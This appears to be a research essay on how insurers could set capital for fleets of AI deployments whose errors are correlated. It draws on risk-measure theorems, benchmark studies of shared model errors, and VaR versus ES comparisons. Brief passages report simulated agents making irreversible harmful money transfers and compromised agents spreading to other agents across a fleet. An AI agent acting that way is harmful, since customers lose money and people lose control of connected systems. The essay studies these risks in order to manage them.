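Zinner's newer data deserve more weight. Ten models answered the same 1,500 fresh questions, and after the adjustment, models from different families still had a small positive dependence of 0.068 (interval 0.039 to 0.093).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two other causes of joint failure: how often each model errs and how strongly the errors are correlated. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is

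p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true-or-false claims, mostly using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that a second model's accuracy matters more than its family.

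The paper's correlation covers easy and hard claims together, so it doesn't conflict with Zinner's residual. It deserves more weight than Zinner's result on whether a backup from another provider would catch an error, because the backup faces the same hard cases. However, the paper tested verdicts on fixed claims, without reasoning, and not the work of agents.

The conclusion that correlation matters little depends on high error rates. Many of these classifiers were wrong about one time in five, so two of them would often err together by chance. But two deployments that each have a 1% chance of loss would both lose only 0.01% of the time by chance. A correlation of 0.36 raises this to 0.37%, so almost all of the joint losses come from the correlation. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 would cut joint losses by more than a quarter.

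If a question reaches many customers, a shared error leads to the same claims whether the question was hard or the model was defective. The remedy, however, depends on the cause. In the Fermi study, errors were about two-thirds as correlated between different models as between copies of one model, so switching half of a fleet to another model would have removed only about a third of the correlation between the two halves. Better information or a human expert might help with the rest.

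### From test questions to deployments

In all of these studies, every copy or model answered the same question, whereas two deployments usually receive different ones. Under the Fermi study's formula, two copies share the error c only when they have the same problem. If any two deployments have a probability s of facing the same problem, errors on different problems are unrelated, and the model's average error is known, then the correlation between the deployments is s × 0.906.

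A benchmark sets s to one. If s is 1%, the correlation is 0.009 and a fleet of 10,000 deployments is equivalent to about 109 independent ones. If s is one in 10,000, the fleet is equivalent to about 5,200. Even if the benchmark correlation is exactly right, the effective number depends heavily on s, which none of these researchers measured.

In some markets, such as hiring, s must be high because applicants send the same résumé to many employers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who rank the same applicants for the same job and interview the top quarter. When each employer used a language model picked at random, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random. Presumably any good recruiter would have rejected some of those applicants, so not all of the difference is error. For assistants that work on each company's own code, s is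 probably much lower, except when many companies use the same faulty library.

Benchmarks also measure errors rather than financial losses. Suppose two deployments are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, but people catch 95% of the errors before any loss occurs. Each deployment then has a 1% chance of loss. If the people check independently, the correlation between the losses is only about 0.02. If both businesses use another copy of the model as the checker instead, the correlation could stay much closer to 0.5, because the checker may miss the same errors. Benchmark accuracy and error correlation would be the same under either arrangement.

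Losses also differ in size, but an error in a restaurant's menu and one in a merger agreement each count as one wrong answer. An insurer would need to know whether the shared errors are concentrated in work where mistakes cost the most. Hard questions may well be more common in that work.

Benchmarks could make a fleet look too safe in other ways. Researchers normally test fixed weights over a short period, so their results leave out flawed updates, server faults and withdrawals, and most tests include no attacker. In one experiment that resembles a common shock, Zinner gave the models instructions that conflicted severely in meaning, and joint failures became 4.3 times as frequent. Zinner presents this as proof that such a mechanism exists, not as an estimate of how often it operates.

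### Records that would close the gap

The missing evidence would have to come from fleets themselves. For each deployment, an insurer would need monthly records of the model version, the application and its settings, the number and type of tasks, and the losses, even if zero. It would also need the date of each error, because claims from one flaw can arrive months apart, and enough detail about the cause to recognize the same flaw in different claims. To estimate s, somebody would have to compare different customers' inputs. Providers could do this more easily than insurers, within the limits of customer privacy.

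An insurer could look for correlation in simple monthly counts of losing deployments. Correlation raises the variance of these counts by the same factor by which it reduces the effective number of deployments, so with 10,000 deployments a correlation of just 0.0001 doubles the variance. Two years of counts would be enough to estimate the variance to within about 30%, so the insurer would have a good chance of noticing the doubling if it first allowed for growth in the fleet and changes in what customers do.

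Such counts include only the shocks that occurred during those two years. To study other shocks, a provider could run a flawed version it has withdrawn, such as the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, on a sample of recorded inputs from many customers. Reviewers could then estimate what share of deployments would have lost money and how much they would have lost.

The probability of such a flaw would remain uncertain. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA about separately written programs. They argue that when failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that the programs fail independently, and that subjective arguments are too weak to replace experimental evidence. A flaw with a 0.2% yearly probability is far more likely than the failures they considered, but an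 insurer watching one fleet would still wait 500 years, on average, to see it.

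## What the theorems say about unexpected losses

An insurer that can't measure how a fleet's losses depend on one another can still work out two limiting cases, one where the losses diversify as the fleet grows and one where they are comonotone. Nendel, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proved in May 2026 how unexpected losses behave in each case. The theorems are about large credit and insurance portfolios, not AI, and they apply to a fleet of AI deployments only if the fleet meets their premises.

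### Premises of the diversification theorem

Suppose an insurer holds an amount wᵢ of each loss Lᵢ, whose expected value is mᵢ. Nendel calls wᵢ a portfolio weight, which has nothing to do with a model's weights. The total loss is w₁L₁ + … + wₙLₙ, and the total portfolio weight is T = w₁ + … + wₙ. If the insurer covers 10,000 deployments on equal terms, each wᵢ is 1 and T is 10,000. The average deviation from the expected loss is

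Dₙ = [w₁(L₁ − m₁) + … + wₙ(Lₙ − mₙ)] / T.

For ordinary money losses, Nendel's Theorem 2.2 has three premises:

- The losses satisfy a weighted weak law of large numbers. For any margin ε > 0, the probability that Dₙ is further than ε from zero goes to zero as n grows.
- The deviations are uniformly integrable. Values of |Dₙ| above a high enough threshold contribute almost nothing to its average, and one threshold works for portfolios of every size.
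- The risk measure R gives zero for a loss of zero. It is also monotone (larger losses never get a lower figure) and cash-additive (a certain loss of $1 million adds $1 million).

Both VaR and ES satisfy the last premise. The theorem does not require subadditivity, so it covers VaR even though VaR sometimes penalizes pooling.

For ES, the losses must satisfy uniform integrability as well as the weak law. Suppose a portfolio's average loss is n dollars with probability 1/n and otherwise zero. As n grows, the average is almost certain to be zero, so the weak law holds with every mᵢ set to zero. But once n reaches 200, the 99.5% ES is $200 and stays there, because the loss grows as fast as its probability shrinks. Uniform integrability excludes this case. VaR doesn't need this condition because it doesn't depend on the size of losses beyond its level.

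For insurance claims, the uniform integrability condition for ES is easy to satisfy if each mᵢ is the true expected loss and these stay bounded. Claims are never negative, so the average loss can't fall below its mean by more than the mean itself. Once the average loss is nearly always close to its mean, the expected amount by which it falls below the mean is therefore negligible. The expected amount by which it exceeds the mean is the same, so that is negligible too.

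That argument fails if the expected loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) reviews losses whose probability of exceeding x falls roughly in proportion to x⁻ᵃ. If the tail parameter a is below 1, the mean is infinite. Studies cited in the paper estimate this parameter at 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses.

Pooling independent losses can increase each person's risk when the losses have an infinite mean. The Lévy distribution, which has a tail parameter of 1/2, is an example. The average of n independent Lévy losses has the same distribution as n times a single loss, so if 100 people share their losses equally, each person's share has the same distribution as 100 times the loss they would have faced alone. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025) describes a similar result for Pareto losses, which are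 also heavy-tailed. If their mean is infinite, any weighted average of independent Pareto losses is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given amount.

Chen and Wang accept that real losses are finite, because there is only so much money in the world. They argue that infinite-mean models still often fit the data better, and that capping such a model can give misleading results. A policy limit gives every claim a finite mean, but if the limit is very high, an insurer may need an enormous number of policies before the average claim gets close to that mean.

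### Why the unexpected loss becomes negligible

Theorem 2.2 states that two conditions on a risk measure are equivalent. The first is that the measure's value for any non-negative loss goes to zero as the loss is scaled down to zero. The second is that, for every portfolio meeting the premises, the measure's value for the average loss approaches the average expected loss.

VaR and ES meet the first condition automatically because they are positively homogeneous, meaning that halving every loss halves the figure. Multiplying the average loss by T then gives the result for the total:

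[R(total loss) − expected total loss] / T → 0.

Capital per unit of weight is the unexpected loss divided by the total portfolio weight. The unexpected loss may keep growing with the portfolio, but it grows more slowly than the total weight, so the ratio goes to zero.

For ES, Nendel's proof comes down to five steps:

1. Subtract the average expected loss from the average loss. By cash-additivity, the figure falls by exactly that amount, so the unexpected loss per unit of weight is R(Dₙ).
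2. The weak law and uniform integrability together make the expected size of Dₙ go to zero. Choose portfolio sizes n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, far enough apart that the expected size of the k-th deviation is at most 4⁻ᵏ.
3. Multiply the size of the k-th deviation by 2ᵏ and add up all these products. The sum, B, has an expected value of at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. So B is a single loss with a finite mean, and the k-th deviation is never larger than 2⁻ᵏB.
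4. By monotonicity, R of the k-th deviation is at most R(2⁻ᵏB), which equals 2⁻ᵏR(B) and goes to zero. The same argument with −B bounds it from below.
5. Any infinite list of portfolio sizes contains a sequence like the one in step 2. R(Dₙ) therefore can't stay away from zero along any list, so it goes to zero for the whole sequence.

Föllmer and Weber object to positive homogeneity, but without it we can infer little about the total loss from a result about the average loss.

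The entropic risk measure, (1/θ) ln E[exp(θL)], is monotone and cash-additive but not positively homogeneous. A larger θ gives more weight to large losses. When losses are independent, the measure for the total loss is the sum of the measures for each loss. With θ set to one per million dollars, a deployment with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 has a risk measure of $1,051, made up of $1,000 in expected loss and $51 in unexpected loss. Each additional identical, independent deployment adds another $51 of unexpected loss, so an insurer using this measure needs the same capital per deployment however many it covers.

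A measure can also be positively homogeneous and still give no reduction for diversification. One example is the worst possible loss, which is $1 billion for the 10,000 independent deployments. Theorem 2.2 excludes this measure because it has no finite value for a loss without an upper limit. Nendel has a separate theorem for bounded losses, where the measure must also be continuous. Continuity implies that the measure of a $100,000 loss shrinks to zero as the probability of the loss does. The worst possible loss fails this condition because it stays at $100,000 however unlikely the loss becomes.

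### How fast the unexpected loss grows

Nendel's theorem gives no rate. *Asymptotic Analysis of Risk Premia Under Linear Risk Sharing* (Knispel, Laeven and Svindland, 2021) gives one for independent losses that satisfy the strong law of large numbers and the central limit theorem. The premium is what each member of a pool would pay to be rid of its share of the pool's risk. If the n members share the risk equally and judge it by a measure like ES, the premium shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If they maximize expected utility instead, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

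With ES, this premium is the unexpected loss per member, so the whole pool's unexpected loss is approximately

σ√n × (ES of a standard normal variable).

At the 99.5% level, the last factor is 2.89. For the 10,000 independent deployments, σ√n is $995,000, and multiplying the two gives $2.9 million, close to the exact figure of $3.0 million. An insurer with a hundred times as many such deployments needs about ten times as much capital.

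The standard deviation of the total can grow faster than this and still satisfy Nendel's premises. Suppose the 10,000 deployments run on 100 separate models with independent flaws, and the 100 deployments on each model always lose together. The standard deviation of the total is then ten times as high, at $9.95 million. If the number of models and the number of deployments per model both grow in proportion to √n, the standard deviation grows in proportion to n^(3/4), which is slower than n. The unexpected loss per deployment therefore still approaches zero, but an insurer has to become very large to benefit.

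### Unexpected losses in a comonotone portfolio

Nendel writes that "pooling effects automatically carry over from expected losses to unexpected losses", but this applies only to portfolios that satisfy the weak law. A comonotone portfolio of identically distributed, uncertain losses does not satisfy it, so the result does not imply that every sufficiently large fleet needs little capital per deployment.

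*Extreme Negative Dependence and Risk Aggregation* (Wang and Wang, 2014) explains why adding positions with comonotone losses does not spread risk. If comonotone losses all have the same distribution, they all equal one random loss Z, with mean m. The average loss is therefore Z however many positions the insurer adds, so it does not converge to m.

The total loss is T × Z. A positively homogeneous measure gives it a figure of T × R(Z), and the expected total is T × m. The unexpected loss is therefore

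T × (R(Z) − m).

When the copies' losses are comonotone, the fleet's unexpected loss grows in direct proportion to the number of deployments. Each deployment adds R(Z) − m, the risk of a single loss minus its expected value. In the running example, m is $1,000 and R(Z) is $100,000 under both VaR and ES at 99.5%, so each deployment adds $99,000. The unexpected loss for 10,000 deployments is therefore $990 million, compared with about $3 million if their losses were independent.

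A fleet's unexpected loss can grow this way even if its losses aren't comonotone. The weak law also fails for the fleet with the 0.2% shared flaw, and its unexpected loss stays at about $39,800 per deployment however large the fleet becomes.

### The risk ratio

Nendel's Theorem 4.2 compares a diversified portfolio with a comonotone one. Losses in the diversified portfolio satisfy the weak law of large numbers, have the same positive mean m, and have moments that stay bounded. In the comonotone portfolio, each loss has the same risk R(Z). The risk measure must be comonotonically additive, as VaR and ES are.

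The comonotone portfolio's risk is exactly T × R(Z). The diversified portfolio's risk divided by T approaches m, by Theorem 2.2. Dividing the first by the second cancels T, and the risk ratio approaches

R(Z)/m.

This limit is the same whatever the diversified portfolio's dependence structure. Nendel allows the comonotone losses to have a different mean from the diversified ones, but the ratio then reflects both dependence and the difference in expected cost. Isolating the effect of dependence requires giving both portfolios the same marginal distributions.

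Nendel works out the ratio for two kinds of loss. The first is a yes-or-no loss of 1 with probability p, so m is p. If the VaR level α is above 1 − p, the probability of no loss, then VaR is 1 and the ratio is 1/p. For ES, if p is at least 1 − α, the worst 1 − α of cases are all losses, so ES is 1. If p is smaller, ES is p/(1 − α). Dividing by p gives a ratio of 1/max(p, 1 − α) in both cases.

The second is an exponential loss, which exceeds x with probability exp(−x/m). Setting this probability equal to 1 − α gives a VaR of −m ln(1 − α), so the ratio is −ln(1 − α), or 5.3 at 99.5%. Once an exponential loss passes any threshold, it exceeds that threshold by m on average, so ES is larger than VaR by m and its ratio is 6.3.

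The fourth row of the table combines the two, with a 1% chance of a loss whose size is exponentially distributed.

| One deployment's loss | VaR ratio at 99.5% | ES ratio at 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no, 5% chance | 20 | 20 |
| Yes-or-no, 1% chance | 100 | 100 |
| Yes-or-no, 0.4% chance | 0 | 200 |
| 1% chance, exponential size | 69 | 169 |
| Exponential | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Knowing only that losses are comonotone, an insurer can therefore say little about how much more capital it needs. The increase depends heavily on the marginal distribution and is greatest for rare, large losses. It is limited for non-negative losses, because the worst 1 − α of cases can't contribute more than the whole mean m, so ES is at most m/(1 − α). At the 99.5% level, the ratio for ES therefore can't exceed 200, and neither can the ratio for VaR, because VaR is never higher than ES.

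The zero in the third row appears because VaR misses joint losses rarer than its threshold, as it did with the 0.2% flaw.

Nendel proves similar results for a family of insurance premiums that exaggerate the probability of large losses. The insurer replaces the probability that a loss exceeds x with a higher number, adds these numbers up over all x, and multiplies the total by a constant C to cover its costs and profit. If it uses the square root of each probability, a 1% chance of losing $100,000 counts as a 10% chance, and the premium is C × $10,000. In a large diversified fleet, the average loss is nearly certain, so the exaggeration has almost no effect and the premium per deployment falls to C × $1,000. The first premium is 10 times the second, whereas VaR or ES gives a ratio of 100 for the same loss.

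Real portfolios approach the limit slowly as they grow. In the running example, the ES ratio is 77 for 10,000 deployments and 97 for a million, and it comes within 1% of 100 at about eight million. De Vecchi and colleagues found the same slow convergence in their loan example, where the 99.9% VaR for 1,000 borrowers was 50 times the figure from ordinary years. This factor reaches 100 only at 100,000 borrowers. The factor's limit is at least 111, above Nendel's 100, because the comparison excludes the worst years and so uses a default rate of 0.9% instead of 1%.

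### Why unexpected losses have no limiting ratio

The risk ratio compares total risk, which includes the expected loss, but capital covers only the unexpected loss. The ratio of unexpected losses behaves very differently, increasing without limit as T grows if R(Z) is above m. Its numerator, T × (R(Z) − m), grows in proportion to T, while its denominator grows more slowly.

For independent losses, the denominator grows as √n, and so does the ratio. The next table shows both ratios, calculated with ES at 99.5%, for deployments that each have a 1% chance of losing $100,000.

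| Deployments | Unexpected loss, independent | Unexpected loss, comonotone | Ratio of unexpected losses | Ratio of total risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99,000 | $99,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | $381,000 | $9.9 million | 26 | 21 |
| 10,000 | $3.0 million | $990 million | 330 | 77 |
| 1,000,000 | $28.9 million | $99,000 million | 3,400 | 97 |

An insurer could easily apply the limit of 100 to the wrong quantity. If it multiplied the $3 million of capital it had calculated for 10,000 independent deployments by 100, it would hold $300 million, less than a third of what a comonotone fleet needs. If it multiplied the total ES of $13 million by 100, it would get $1.3 billion, more than the fleet can lose.

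The ratio R(Z)/m should be multiplied by the expected total loss, T × m. The product is exactly T × R(Z) for a portfolio of any size. In the running example, this is 100 × $10 million, or $1 billion, and subtracting the expected $10 million leaves $990 million of unexpected loss.

### The largest risk that any dependence structure allows

The comonotone portfolio is one alternative to diversification, and Theorem 4.5 covers all of them. Suppose an insurer knows that every loss has the same distribution as Z but not how the losses depend on one another. Nendel asks for the largest value a coherent risk measure could assign to the total loss.

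If the measure depends only on the distribution of a loss, the answer takes two steps:

1. By subadditivity, the figure for the total is at most the sum of the separate figures. Each of them is wᵢ × R(Z), because losses with the same distribution get the same figure. The total is therefore at most T × R(Z).
2. If all the losses are equal to Z, the figure is exactly T × R(Z), so the bound is the actual maximum.

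The comonotone total therefore has the largest risk that any dependence structure allows. The ratio of that risk to the risk of a diversified portfolio again approaches R(Z)/m. ES meets the conditions, so no dependence structure can raise the 99.5% ES of the 10,000 deployments above $1 billion. Some coherent measures depend on when losses occur as well as on their distribution, for example by counting losses during a war more heavily than equally likely losses in peacetime. For such measures, Nendel's general formula replaces R(Z) with the highest risk of any loss that has Z's distribution.

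The same ordering holds for reinsurance. Deelstra, Dhaene and Vanmaele (2009), in *An overview of comonotonicity and its applications in finance and insurance*, review the proof that, for given marginal distributions, the comonotone total is the largest in convex order. So if a reinsurer pays whatever part of the total exceeds a fixed amount, its expected payment is highest when the losses are comonotone. This holds for any fixed amount, and the individual losses can have different distributions.

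Suppose the reinsurer pays everything above $20 million. If the 10,000 deployments have comonotone losses, the reinsurer pays $980 million in 1% of years, or $9.8 million a year on average. With the 0.2% shared flaw, it pays about $2 million a year on average. With independent losses it pays almost nothing, because $20 million is ten standard deviations above the expected total loss.

Other dependence structures can also reach the maximum at a particular ES level. The losses in the example of home buyers and sellers reach it at 99.5%, and the weakly correlated losses De Vecchi and colleagues constructed reach it at every level beyond their cutoff.

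Theorem 4.5 does not apply to VaR, which isn't subadditive. According to *Weak comonotonicity* (2018), the worst-case VaR is very hard to calculate and comes from a complicated dependence structure. For large portfolios of identically distributed losses, however, Wang and Wang show that the worst-case VaR per position approaches the ES of a single loss, which can be far above the comonotone VaR.

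For example, if 10,000 deployments each have a 0.4% chance of losing $100,000 and their losses are comonotone, the fleet's 99.5% VaR is zero. If instead bad years have a probability of 0.51% and a random 78% of the deployments lose in each one, every deployment still has a 0.4% chance of loss, but the fleet's VaR is about $780 million. The highest VaR possible with these individual risks is close to $800 million, which is also the fleet's ES when losses are comonotone.

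## Whether comonotone totals can set capital for a fleet

An insurer that can't estimate how a fleet's losses depend on one another could try to do without the estimate. It could set capital as if the losses were comonotone, in four steps:

1. Estimate the distribution of one deployment's yearly loss.
2. Calculate the ES of that loss, for example at 99.5%.
3. Add up these figures for all the deployments.
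4. Subtract the expected total loss, which premiums cover, and hold the rest as capital.

In the running example, the insurer would hold $99,000 for each deployment, or $990 million for the fleet of 10,000.

The comonotone total can be computed from the marginal distributions alone, and Nendel considers dependence much harder to infer than marginals. The charge for a new customer doesn't depend on who else is in the fleet, so an underwriter can quote it immediately. No dependence structure gives a higher ES than the comonotone one, so a correlation the insurer failed to measure can't raise the fleet's ES above the total.

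A modest correlation in the claims records would not justify holding less capital either, because De Vecchi and colleagues constructed weakly correlated losses whose total reaches the comonotone expected shortfall (ES) at high enough confidence levels.

### How much the comonotone total overcharges

Each deployment in the three fleets below has practically the same marginal loss distribution, with a 1% yearly chance of a $100,000 loss. The premium is the expected loss plus an illustrative 6% yearly return to the investors who supply the capital.

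| Fleet of 10,000 | 99.5% ES | Capital | Capital per deployment | Premium per deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $13 million | $3 million | $300 | $1,018 |
| 0.2% shared flaw | $408 million | $398 million | $39,800 | $3,388 |
| Comonotone losses | $1,000 million | $990 million | $99,000 | $6,940 |

If the fleet has the 0.2% shared flaw, the comonotone method requires two and a half times as much capital as the fleet's actual ES does. If the flaw causes only one deployment in ten to lose $100,000, the fleet's ES is $48 million and its expected loss is $8.2 million, so it needs about $40 million of capital. The comonotone method requires 25 times as much.

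The $1 billion is also the most that the 10,000 customers could claim, so in this example the method means holding capital equal to the entire sum insured. The Basel Committee rejected that approach for banks as inefficient.

Gomes discusses a similar ceiling for companies that sell AI subscriptions with a usage cap. Their costs can never exceed the sum of all users' caps, but Gomes calls this bound loose and sets the reserve from the distribution of the total cost. Gomes starts by assuming that users are independent, though, and costs would reach the bound in a month when something drove every user to the cap.

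Customers would gain nothing from an insurer that held the full sum insured, because a business that could raise money on the same terms could set aside its own $100,000 at about the same yearly cost. Many businesses would probably go without insurance and have no cover when a shared flaw hit them. So the highest capital requirement isn't necessarily the safest for the people the insurance should protect.

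The size of the overcharge depends on where the large losses come from. If idiosyncratic failures cost $1,000 instead of $100,000, while the shared flaw still costs every deployment $100,000, the worst 0.5% of cases for one deployment consist of 0.2% with the flaw and 0.3% with a $1,000 failure. The deployment's ES is then $40,600, and the comonotone total is $406 million, which is close to the fleet's actual ES of about $400 million. The method overcharges when customers also have large losses of their own, because the comonotone total is calculated as if those losses coincided too.

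An insurer could avoid most of the overcharge by treating the two kinds of loss separately. In the original example, it would count the shared part as comonotone, which gives $400 million, and pool the idiosyncratic part as independent, which gives about $11 million. ES is subadditive, so the fleet's ES can't exceed the sum of the two, about $411 million. But to split the loss this way, the insurer has to assign a probability to the shared flaw, and the comonotone method was appealing because it seemed not to need one.

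### What VaR leaves out

European insurers set their capital by VaR at the 99.5% level, which doesn't capture the flaw because its annual probability is only 0.2%. The fleet's VaR is about $10.5 million, compared with $12.7 million for independent deployments. After subtracting the expected loss of $10 million, an insurer would need only $0.5 million of capital for the fleet, compared with $2.7 million for independent deployments, even though the fleet costs $1 billion in one year out of 500.

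Adding up the deployments' separate VaRs does not always solve this. It works in the running example, where each VaR is $100,000, the same as the ES. But if the shared flaw is the fleet's only risk, each deployment has a 0.2% chance of losing $100,000, so its 99.5% VaR is zero. The comonotone total is then also zero, and subtracting the expected loss of $2 million gives a capital requirement of minus $2 million.

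ES gives $400 million for the same fleet, which is a far better answer but still less than the $1 billion the flaw costs when it appears. ES is lower because it averages the flaw years with the loss-free years that make up the other three-fifths of the tail. An insurer with $400 million could pay 40 cents for each dollar of claims and would then be insolvent.

A supervisor who accepts insolvency in 0.5% of years has no reason to object to an insurer that would fail in only 0.2% of years. The supervisor might object if 50 insurers each covered part of the same fleet, because all 50 would fail in the same year.

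Nagaraj and Lee found a similar gap for a single agent in their customer-service simulation. Some of its harmful actions were irreversible transfers of money, with a median of $80,000. Without controls, the agent's 99% VaR was about $17,000 and its 99% ES about $166,000. As they added human review and ways to reverse mistakes, VaR fell below the $2,500 they had set as acceptable, but ES never did. The controls made the large transfers rare enough to lie beyond the VaR threshold, but each one still cost as much as before.

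Comonotone losses are not even the worst case for VaR. Take two deployments that each have a 0.4% chance of losing $100,000:

| Dependence | Outcome | 99.5% VaR of the pair | 99.5% ES of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comonotone | Both lose in 0.4% of years | $0 | $160,000 |
| Never in the same year | One loses in 0.8% of years | $100,000 | $100,000 |

VaR and ES rank the two pairs in opposite order. According to *Weak comonotonicity*, comonotone losses are neither sufficient nor necessary for the worst VaR.

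*The upper copula capacity* (2026) describes how to calculate the true worst case by finding, for each amount x, the highest probability that the total exceeds x under any dependence structure, and then working back from these probabilities to the VaR. Most known results cover only weighted sums of losses.

A supervisor who must use VaR can add up ES figures instead of doing the calculation. The VaR of a total never exceeds its ES, which never exceeds the sum of the separate ES figures, so that sum is an upper bound on the VaR for every dependence structure. Wang and Wang's result on the worst-case VaR shows that the bound is also tight for a large fleet of identically distributed losses.

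### A flaw with no loss history

The method begins with the distribution of one deployment's loss, which nobody has the claims data to estimate well. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) notes that no history of settled AI-agent claims exists yet and proposes using traces, the logs of what an agent did during a task. Fixed rules score each action, for instance by how irreversible it is and how much it can reach. Combining these scores with the customer's assets and the policy's terms gives an estimate of the loss the customer could claim.

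In a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, this reduced the average pricing error to $569 per task, from about $17,700 when all customers of a product paid the same price. Experts who audited 300 of the loss estimates accepted 295 unchanged. The results suggest that traces can be used to distinguish risky customers from safe ones. They don't show how close the prices would come to real claims, because the losses were also simulated.

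Xu and colleagues also calculate how many tasks an insurer must observe before prices based on traces beat a flat price. The calculation assumes the tasks are independent, which a shared flaw would violate. Elsewhere, they model a faulty update that hits all customers at once. With the 0.2% flaw, the standard deviation of the average claim would never fall below about $4,430, more than four times the expected loss. They conclude that better pricing of individual customers must be combined with limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop.

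A flaw that has never appeared is missing from both the traces and the claims, but this matters little in the running example. In years without the flaw, an insurer would see losses in 0.8% of deployments instead of 1%. Each deployment's ES would still be $100,000, so the insurer would still get the right ceiling, a comonotone total of $1 billion, even if it had never thought of the flaw.

The comonotone total fails in the case where it seemed most accurate, when ordinary failures cost $1,000 and the flaw costs $100,000. From years without the flaw, the insurer would estimate an ES of $1,000 per deployment and a comonotone total of $10 million, when the total should be $406 million. The large loss is missing from the marginal distribution, and assuming the strongest possible dependence can't make up for that.

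The insurer can add the flaw by guessing its probability, but then the guess sets the capital. As long as the probability p is below 0.5%, the flaw's contribution to the 99.5% ES is

p/0.005 × $1 billion.

A guess of 0.05% gives $100 million and a guess of 0.2% gives $400 million, so two underwriters whose guesses differ by a factor of four get capital figures that differ by the same factor. The contribution reaches $1 billion at 0.5%, and higher guesses don't raise it.

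Experience with one fleet can't settle a disagreement about how likely the flaw is. To show with 95% confidence that its yearly probability is below 0.5%, an insurer would need 598 years without the flaw, since 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is about 5%. A supervisor who combined the records of 20 fleets would still need 30 years, and would have to assume that their flaws were independent and equally likely. Providers replace their models much faster than that. Any capital figure below the $1 billion ceiling therefore depends on a judgment that the flaw is unlikely.

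Catastrophe insurers often make such judgments, but they can relate a hurricane's measured wind speed to past damage. Leung and colleagues point out that a failure in a widely used model has no obvious severity scale. An insurer would have to guess both how likely the flaw is and how much it would cost each customer.

The probability of a shared flaw may also change from year to year. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes safety requirements for AI developers modeled on the capital buffers that banks build up during credit booms. The requirements would tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly and relax when progress slows, guided by a public index. If fast releases do bring more shared flaws, capital set in a year of slow progress would be too low in a year of fast progress. The size of the shortfall is unclear, because an index of capabilities doesn't measure the probability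 of a flaw.

### Losses with an infinite mean

If a deployment's loss has an infinite mean, its ES is infinite at every level, so the comonotone method gives no usable capital figure. VaR is still finite, but adding up VaRs can set capital too low even when the fleet's losses are independent.

Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2022), in *An unexpected stochastic dominance*, prove this for Pareto losses. Their simplest case is a loss that is never below 1 and exceeds any larger amount x with probability 1/x. Its mean is infinite. Suppose two businesses with such losses, independent of each other, agree to pay half of the total each. For this share to exceed x, it is enough that one of the two losses exceeds 2x − 1, because the other is at least 1. The probability that this happens is

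2/(2x − 1) − 1/(2x − 1)²,

which is always higher than 1/x, the probability that a business would lose more than x on its own.

When two businesses share losses, each pays less for its own but also pays when the other has one. The first effect usually outweighs the second in the worst cases. For these losses, the second is stronger at every amount, so sharing raises VaR at every level.

The two-business pool is only slightly worse than no pool, with a 1.03% chance of a share above 100 instead of 1%. The difference grows with more members and a heavier tail. For 10,000 independent Pareto losses with a tail parameter of 0.7, which is at the upper end of the estimates for cyber losses, the 99.5% VaR of the total is roughly 50 times the sum of the separate VaRs. A comonotone fleet would need capital equal to that sum, so a VaR-based insurer that assumed comonotonicity for these losses would hold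 about a fiftieth of the capital an independent fleet requires.

Chen and colleagues extend the result to losses that occur only after a rare trigger, whether the businesses share one trigger or have separate ones. A fleet could resemble the shared-trigger case if a single flaw affected every customer but the damage varied independently between them. Chen and colleagues left open whether spreading such losses more evenly always adds further risk. *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* reports that later work proved it does for Pareto losses.

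They also prove that the result depends on the infinite mean. Suppose identically distributed losses have a finite mean, and a pool's average loss is at least as likely as a single loss to exceed any given amount. The expected shortfall (ES) of the average is then at least that of a single loss. By subadditivity it is also at most that of a single loss, so the two are equal at every level. This is possible only if the losses are comonotone, and identically distributed comonotone losses are all equal. In any other pool of identically distributed losses with a finite mean, there is some amount that the average is less likely than a single loss to exceed.

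A policy limit makes the mean finite, so the ES total is a ceiling again. But the insurer has to choose the limit, and that choice largely determines the capital. With a tail parameter of 0.7, each tenfold increase in a high limit roughly doubles the ES. A finite maximum also doesn't always make pooling helpful. Chen and colleagues cite a 2007 result by Ibragimov and Walden on one family of symmetric losses with infinite means. Even after a cutoff removes the extreme values, pooling still spreads the total more widely, as long as the cutoff is high enough.

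### Losses that grow faster than the fleet

The comonotone total is an upper bound only for the marginal distributions that went into it. If each deployment becomes riskier as the fleet grows, figures from last year's smaller fleet will be too low, and multiplying them by the new number of deployments won't correct them.

Nagaraj and Lee show one way in which this could happen. In their Theorem 2.7, each agent can reach c others on average, and a compromised agent infects each of those with probability q. The outcome depends on β = cq, the average number of agents that one compromised agent infects. If β is below 1, the expected number of victims stays small however large the fleet is. If β is above 1, the infection can reach a fraction S of the whole fleet, where

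S = 1 − exp(−βS).

Suppose each agent can reach five others and infects each with probability 0.1, so β is 0.5. An outbreak that starts with one compromised agent then affects two agents on average, including the first. If businesses connect their agents to three times as many others, β rises to 1.5 and S to 0.58. In a fleet of 10,000, an outbreak could then reach about 5,800 agents. An insurer that had watched the fleet for years while β was below 1 would have seen only small incidents.

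Attackers also have more reason to target a larger fleet. Nagaraj and Lee model an attacker whose gain increases with the number of deployments while the cost of the attack stays the same. For example, an attack that costs $1 million to develop and yields $500 per deployment would lose $500,000 against a fleet of 1,000 but make a profit of $4 million against a fleet of 10,000. The probability of the shared loss then depends on the fleet's size, and each new customer raises the risk for existing ones.

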